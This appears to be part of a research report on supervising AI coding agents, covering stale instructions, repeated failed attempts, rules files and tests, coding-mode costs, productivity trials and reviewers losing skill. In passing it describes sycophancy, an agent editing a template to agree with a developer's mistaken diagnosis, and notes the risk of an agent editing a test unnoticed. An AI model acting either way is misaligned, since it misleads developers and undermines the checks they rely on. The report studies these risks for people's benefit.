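One reason agents return to an old instruction after a correction is that it stays in the prompt alongside the new one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in every one, earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse. Over 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that the more often a value changed, the more often the models it tested returned old values. Both papers tested recall, and a single correction in a short session is much easier to handle. The risk should be higher in a long session where the developer has changed the page size from 20 to 50 and then to 25.

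*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a misreading can also persist in the agent's plan and half-finished code after the user corrects it. If the plan still includes a scroll handler, for example, the agent finds it each time it rereads the plan. The remedy is to rewrite the specification with all the current requirements in one place and continue from that.

It's hard to tell from logs how often this happens. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of misalignment episodes to lost context, such as an agent going back to an earlier visual style, and 36.49% to failure to follow an instruction. The second label is a catch-all, so it may include cases where the agent followed an older instruction over a newer one.

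A rejected attempt can also act as a model to copy. Language models tend to repeat patterns from their prompt, and a failed attempt is such a pattern. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this with

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*′)

where *a* is a tool call that failed, *C* is the prompt before the attempt, *C*′ is the same prompt with the failed call and its error message added, and π is the probability that the model writes *a*. If the error message works as intended, *G* is positive, because the model has become less likely to make the same call. *G* was negative for all six models. When the choice was between four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

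To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. This left 83% of the effect, so the effect came mostly from having the text of the call in the prompt, not from how the models read the error. Adding "do not repeat" didn't help. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt and retrying from the original prompt led to the most repetition, because the same prompt tends to produce the same answer.

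These models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones by putting a wrong solution in the prompt and asking for a new one. On one set of math problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 89% to 88%. On problems about code, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Labelling the solution as wrong didn't remove the effect in the open models. The effect seems much smaller in frontier models, at least in math, but neither study tested coding agents on a real project. As a simple precaution, a developer who starts a fresh session can still describe the mistake in the new prompt and leave out the rejected code.

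An agent may also accept a mistaken correction, a tendency known as sycophancy. Suppose exported dates are a day early because the program converts the time zone twice, but the developer insists that the template is to blame. A sycophantic agent would edit the template. UserSWE includes users like this. It tested four agents on 50 tasks, once with a user who was always clear and right, and once with the realistic mix. The mix lowered the score by 0.076 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.066 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.020 for Claude Opus 5, and raised it by 0.042 for Kimi K3. Because the mix also contains vague messages, the effect of wrong advice alone is unknown. SWE-Touch, where agents often left a user's faulty edit in place, suggests that the effect could be larger when the mistake is already in the code.

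### Whether the trouble comes back

A new session normally starts without the old conversation, so a correction doesn't carry over unless somebody saved it or the code makes it obvious.

Tang and colleagues compared neighboring sessions in the same repository. The chance that a session had at least one misalignment episode was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not. This difference could reflect uncorrected habits carrying over from one session to the next, but it could also arise without any carry-over.

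Suppose half of all sessions take place in difficult projects, where 62% of sessions go wrong, and half in easy ones, where 20% do. Suppose also that no session affects the next. A session that went wrong probably belongs to a difficult project, so the next one is likely to go wrong as well:

- after a session that went wrong: (0.62² + 0.20²) ÷ (0.62 + 0.20) = 0.52
- after a session that went well: (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.38 + 0.80) = 0.34

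These match the observed figures almost exactly. Real projects differ in their code, developers, agents and session lengths, and any of these differences could produce such a pattern. The explanation could also be a mixture of stable differences and some carry-over.

Particular problems recur too. Among neighboring sessions that both went wrong, malformed commands followed malformed commands 4.10 times as often as chance would predict, and faulty code followed faulty code 1.61 times as often. The first figure may be higher because the cause often persists between sessions. For example, a developer who uses PowerShell will keep seeing Bash commands until the agent has instructions to use PowerShell. The study didn't track whether developers had to give the same correction twice.

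### Ways to make a correction last

| | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | The harness adds a file of instructions to every session | The model overlooks a rule, or obeys one that is out of date |
| Stored memory | The agent or harness saves notes and adds them to later sessions | The note is wrong or missing, or the harness doesn't retrieve it |
| Automatic check | A program rejects work that breaks the rule | It covers only what somebody has managed to express as a check |
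| Training | The model's maker adjusts the model using records of corrections | It is slow, affects every user and can teach the wrong lesson |

According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code places its rules file, CLAUDE.md, directly after the system prompt, with a note that these instructions override any default behavior. Codex adds a similar file, AGENTS.md. The model sees the project's code only when the agent opens it, so a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" still influences the agent after the project has switched to another method.

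*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the context grew longer and the instructions more complex. Adding a rule to the configuration file after every annoyance could eventually make the whole file less effective, so developers should delete rules as well as add them.

Stored memory saves the developer from writing the rule, but the developer may never read what the agent saved. The agent could save "Use numbered pages" as a note about this one list or as a rule for every list in every project. Memory also reaches the model as text in the prompt, so two notes with different page sizes could cause the same confusion as two conflicting messages in a conversation.

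Automatic checks, like deny rules, work whether or not the model retains the correction. The agent can read the failed check and repair its work before the developer sees it. Tools can also make rules less passive. Tang and colleagues argue that interfaces for adjusting instructions and trust may matter as much as better agents. One example they cite is *Zoro*, a 2026 paper on "active rules" for vibe coding.

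Training could improve how agents handle corrections in general. Tang and colleagues propose using patterns in session logs to design better rewards, and cite Cursor's technical report on its Composer 2 model as recent work that brings agent behavior into training and evaluation. SWE-Together describes an earlier system, CollabLLM, that trained assistants on rewards estimated from conversations with a simulated user. SWE-Together also cites a study in which simulators based on real human behavior produced better collaborators than simulators that were only told to play a role.

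To address the problem of rejected attempts, Cheng and colleagues trained models to start over after judging a draft to be wrong. This recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

Training on pushback is risky because developers also push back when they change their minds or are mistaken. A model rewarded for avoiding complaints could learn to agree with everything. Automatic rewards can also be wrong. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures to be successes. Training a shared model can teach agents to respect a team's preferences, such as a liking for numbered pages, but it isn't a suitable way to record them, so each team still has to store its own.

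### The pagination correction as a rule and a test

As a rule, the correction might read:

> Lists in this application use numbered page links, with 20 items per page. Don't use infinite scroll. Keep the page number in the address, as in `?page=3`.

As a test, it could have a browser do the following:

1. Open the list, scroll to the bottom and confirm that there are still only 20 items.
2. Click "3" and confirm that items 41 to 60 appear.
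3. Open item 47, go back and confirm that items 41 to 60 are still there.

The test is more reliable than the written rule for this list. If the agent builds infinite scroll, the test fails at the first step, regardless of how long the session has run or what else is in the prompt. It also catches a later correction that breaks the page links again. If the team changes the page size to 50 items, the test fails and somebody has to update it, while the outdated rule would stay in its file unnoticed.

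This works only if the test runs automatically before a change can merge and the agent can't edit the test unnoticed. A developer can require a person's approval for any change to the test file.

The rule also applies to the next list, which has no test yet, and it can stop the agent from building infinite scroll, while the test only rejects it afterwards. A third option is a check that rejects any new use of an infinite-scroll library. It would apply to every list in the project, though an agent could still write the scrolling code itself.

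## What supervision costs and what it returns

A browser test for the page links might take a developer ten minutes to write, and it keeps catching infinite scroll for as long as the team runs it. Other kinds of supervision have less obvious benefits. A developer who reads a diff and finds nothing wrong has spent time and attention, but can't tell whether the code was fine or had a fault they missed. Reading a diff well also takes skill, which the developer has to acquire and maintain.

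### Cost and security by coding mode

Baumann and colleagues sorted the SWE-chat sessions by who wrote the committed code. In human-only sessions (25.0% of the total), the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code. In collaborative sessions (33.9%), both wrote some of it. In vibe coding sessions (41.1%), the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
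|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Share of the agent's lines that reached the commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Vibe coding cost about three times as much per line as collaborative coding and introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities. These figures can't establish that developers make software cheaper and safer by writing part of it themselves.

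One problem with the cost measure is that it divides the price of the agent's tokens by all committed lines, including those the developer wrote. If an agent writes 100 lines for $2 and the developer commits them, the cost is $2 per 100 lines. If the developer then writes and commits another 100 lines by hand, the cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, even though the agent was no cheaper, because the developer's work counts as free. The session times also leave out any work the developer did before or after the session.

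The tasks and the people differ too. A developer who knows the code may finish the last few lines by hand, while one who doesn't may keep asking the agent until the feature works. The second session will cost more and count as vibe coding, but part of the extra cost comes from the developer's unfamiliarity with the code. Vibe coding still cost more after Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the kind of request and the type of project. They didn't adjust for developer skill or task difficulty, and they could match costs to committed lines in only 47.7% of sessions.

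The vulnerability counts come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns. Baumann and colleagues ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings. One rule produced 33% of the new findings. It flags automation scripts that refer to outside code by a version label, because the label's owner can later attach it to different code. Another 13% involved JavaScript that builds file paths without checking them. Both patterns are worth fixing, but neither proves that an attacker could get in. A project with no automation scripts can't trigger the first rule.

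The rate for all modes together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits can contain at most about 6% of them. A few very large commits in the other modes, such as a copied library, could therefore make those modes look safer than they are. To find out whether writing some of the code by hand makes it safer, researchers would have to assign developers to a coding mode at random.

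### An experiment with a copilot and an agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), twenty students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which offered suggestions and chat, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in random order. All regularly used Copilot or a similar tool, and none had used an agent. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, either analyzing data, adding a feature or fixing a bug.

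Participants' rate of correct solutions was 35% (±15%) higher with the agent. Among those who solved the task, the average time a person spent on it fell from 25.1 minutes to 12.5.

Chen and colleagues measured the two times differently. For Copilot, they counted the whole task from start to finish, but for the agent, they counted only the time between its last action and its first action after the person's next message. This left out any time participants spent watching the agent work. From start to finish, the tasks took 27.9 minutes with the agent, slightly longer than with Copilot. The agent therefore saved time only for people who had something else to do while it ran, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

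Three-quarters of the participants said the agent was less mentally taxing than Copilot, but 60% disagreed that they would keep using it over Copilot. The study ran in April and May 2025 with the models available then, and newcomers to agents may have been slower to direct them than experienced users would be.

### What has changed since METR's first trial

METR's early-2025 trial is probably the best-known evidence that AI tools can slow developers down. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they thought it had made them faster. The tools they used are now obsolete, and the later evidence mostly suggests that AI saves developers time.

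| | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | With AI or without | 19% more time (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | With AI or without | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | With AI or without | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| November 2026 pilot | Newer model or older one | About 1.8 times as fast |

METR (2026) started the late-2025 trial in August. Developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because developers kept some of the tasks that suited AI best out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty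 without. Other developers refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

An outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld mostly such tasks, the average speed-up would be too low.

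Supervision was also hard to measure in the trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, or used several agents at once, and then couldn't say how long each task had taken them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems. Everyone in this pilot had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so an hour with Fable 5 was equivalent to about 1.8 hours with Opus 4.6. METR counted only people's own time, so the result is a fair measure of how much more a developer gets from an hour of directing a better model. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI.

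People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median claimed speed-up was three times, and the median claimed increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects these figures are too high. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

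Estimates from other data have their own weaknesses. METR (2026) warns that estimates based on agent transcripts probably overstate the overall benefit, because transcripts leave out the tasks people do without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

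Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the different dates at which 718 firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Agents increased the lines of code written by 30%, but the number of completed work items didn't rise significantly, partly because review became a bottleneck. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The data end in March 2026 and measure adoption at the level of the firm. They therefore include developers who hardly used the tools. Still, the gap suggests that a firm can lose much of what it gains from writing more code if it doesn't also find a faster way to check it.

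### Whether expertise still improves results

If agents did all the difficult work themselves, a beginner would get the same results as an expert. Anthropic tested this in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

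Models also rated success on two measures. The looser one is whether the user at least partly achieved their goal. The other, "verified success", requires full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |

Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Most of the gain from expertise came between novice and intermediate, so knowing the subject reasonably well was almost as useful as mastering it.

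A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits how users and Claude divided the work, with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. For example, a person who decides that a list needs numbered pages has to know how readers use it, but may not need to know how to write the component.

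The two measures overlap, which probably exaggerates the effect of expertise. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. A novice might get equally good code without asking for tests. The looser measure of success should be less affected by this overlap, and it shows a gap that is smaller in relative terms but still clear. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

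Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It benefits if people outside software believe they can use the product and if skilled workers believe their knowledge helps them get more from it. That isn't a reason to dismiss the study, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and outsiders can't check the transcripts. An independent group could test the claim by giving people with different levels of knowledge the same task and agent, and having someone judge the results without knowing who produced them.

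### Less work, but demanding supervision

Developers can find an agent useful but tiring to supervise. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

Half of all respondents gave both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, about 52% would be expected to give both (0.83 × 0.63), so developers who find supervision demanding seem about as likely as anyone else to feel that agents lighten their work. Both can be true because an agent can, for example, replace four hours of typing with one hour of more intense checking.

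Respondents most often found it demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written (59%). Next came tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and then uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). The students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did less of this. They ran one agent on a short task, and nobody would depend on the code afterwards, which may be why so many of them found working with the agent less mentally demanding.

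Some developers respond to the load by checking less. Half of the respondents said they sometimes let agent code through without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand (a rank correlation of 0.24). The correlation is weak, and causation could run in either direction, since people who don't understand the code may find monitoring harder.

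Supervision can also change how people feel about the job. About a quarter of respondents enjoyed coding more with agents but also found the work less satisfying. One said that moving from writing code to mostly reviewing it changes "how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

Developers avoid some of the time and effort of supervision by not delegating. Fifty-nine percent work without an agent when that is faster or easier, and 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task themselves. The second reason is similar to the rule for taking over after a correction fails.

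### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in 1983 why automation can make a person's remaining work harder. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is about control rooms, but its argument fits coding agents closely.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over needs more skill than routine operation, because the operator has to work out what went wrong. But operators who only watch get little of the practice they need to keep their skills. People are also bad at watching closely for long when almost nothing happens. A more reliable system therefore leaves its operators less prepared for the failures that remain.

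Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant may do it well because they used to run the plant by hand. Their successors will lack that experience. Most developers who now review agents' work learned by writing code themselves, so their ability to review it is little evidence that people who start their careers with agents will be able to do the same.

A better agent makes this worse in a way that a simple calculation can show. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a fault, *d* the chance that the developer notices it, *L* the time a missed fault would cost, and *c* the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile when

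*pdL* > *c*

In an invented example, a check takes 10 minutes, a missed fault wastes 120 minutes, and the developer notices half of all faults. If 20% of changes are faulty, a check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes on average, so it's just worth doing. If a better agent halves the share of faulty changes, the saving falls to 6 minutes and the developer stops checking. If lack of practice then lowers the developer's chance of noticing a fault from 50% to 25%, a missed fault has to waste 400 minutes, instead of 200, before a 10-minute check is worth doing. Each decision to skip a check was reasonable, but together they made the developer worse at catching the faults that waste the most time.

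### Whether the skill wears away

Good evidence supports Bainbridge's points about difficulty and attention. Developers say the work left to them is the demanding part. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused a smaller share of the commands later in a session.

There is less evidence about skill. The most direct test is a randomized trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published with Anthropic in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs most. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

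People who asked the assistant to explain concepts or the code it had written tended to score better than those who just had it produce the code, although these groups were small and people chose their own approach. The assistant was a chat tool, and an agent that does the whole task could give people even less reason to learn the library.

Other studies measured understanding less directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and 25% said the reverse. Chen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above their own threshold of 0.05. One participant said the agent made it "easy for me not to think". In the Vibe-GUIDE study, developers scored poorly on questions about features they had just built with an agent, but nobody worked without one, so the questions may just have been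 hard.

None of these experiments shows an experienced developer losing a skill. Shen and Tamkin measured whether people learned something new over about an hour. Many developers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI, but that isn't evidence that they couldn't. To test Bainbridge's claim properly, researchers would have to follow experienced developers for a year or more and have some of them regularly work by hand.

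Supervisors may also need different skills from the ones they lose. If Anthropic is right that knowing the subject matters more than a background in software, a developer could forget much of a language's syntax and still direct an agent well. That is plausible for faults that anyone can see. An accountant can go to page 3 of a list, open an item, go back, and notice that the list has returned to page 1. But using the program this way won't reveal a file path that an attacker can manipulate. Someone has to recognize that kind of fault in the code, unless an automatic check or another agent catches it first.

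Doing a task by hand to stay sharp also takes extra time. Still, 51% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. A team that mainly needs people to catch faults might get more from planting a few in agents' changes before review and telling the reviewer afterwards. Reviewers would practice the task they face, and the team would learn how many faults they catch. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with writing code by hand.
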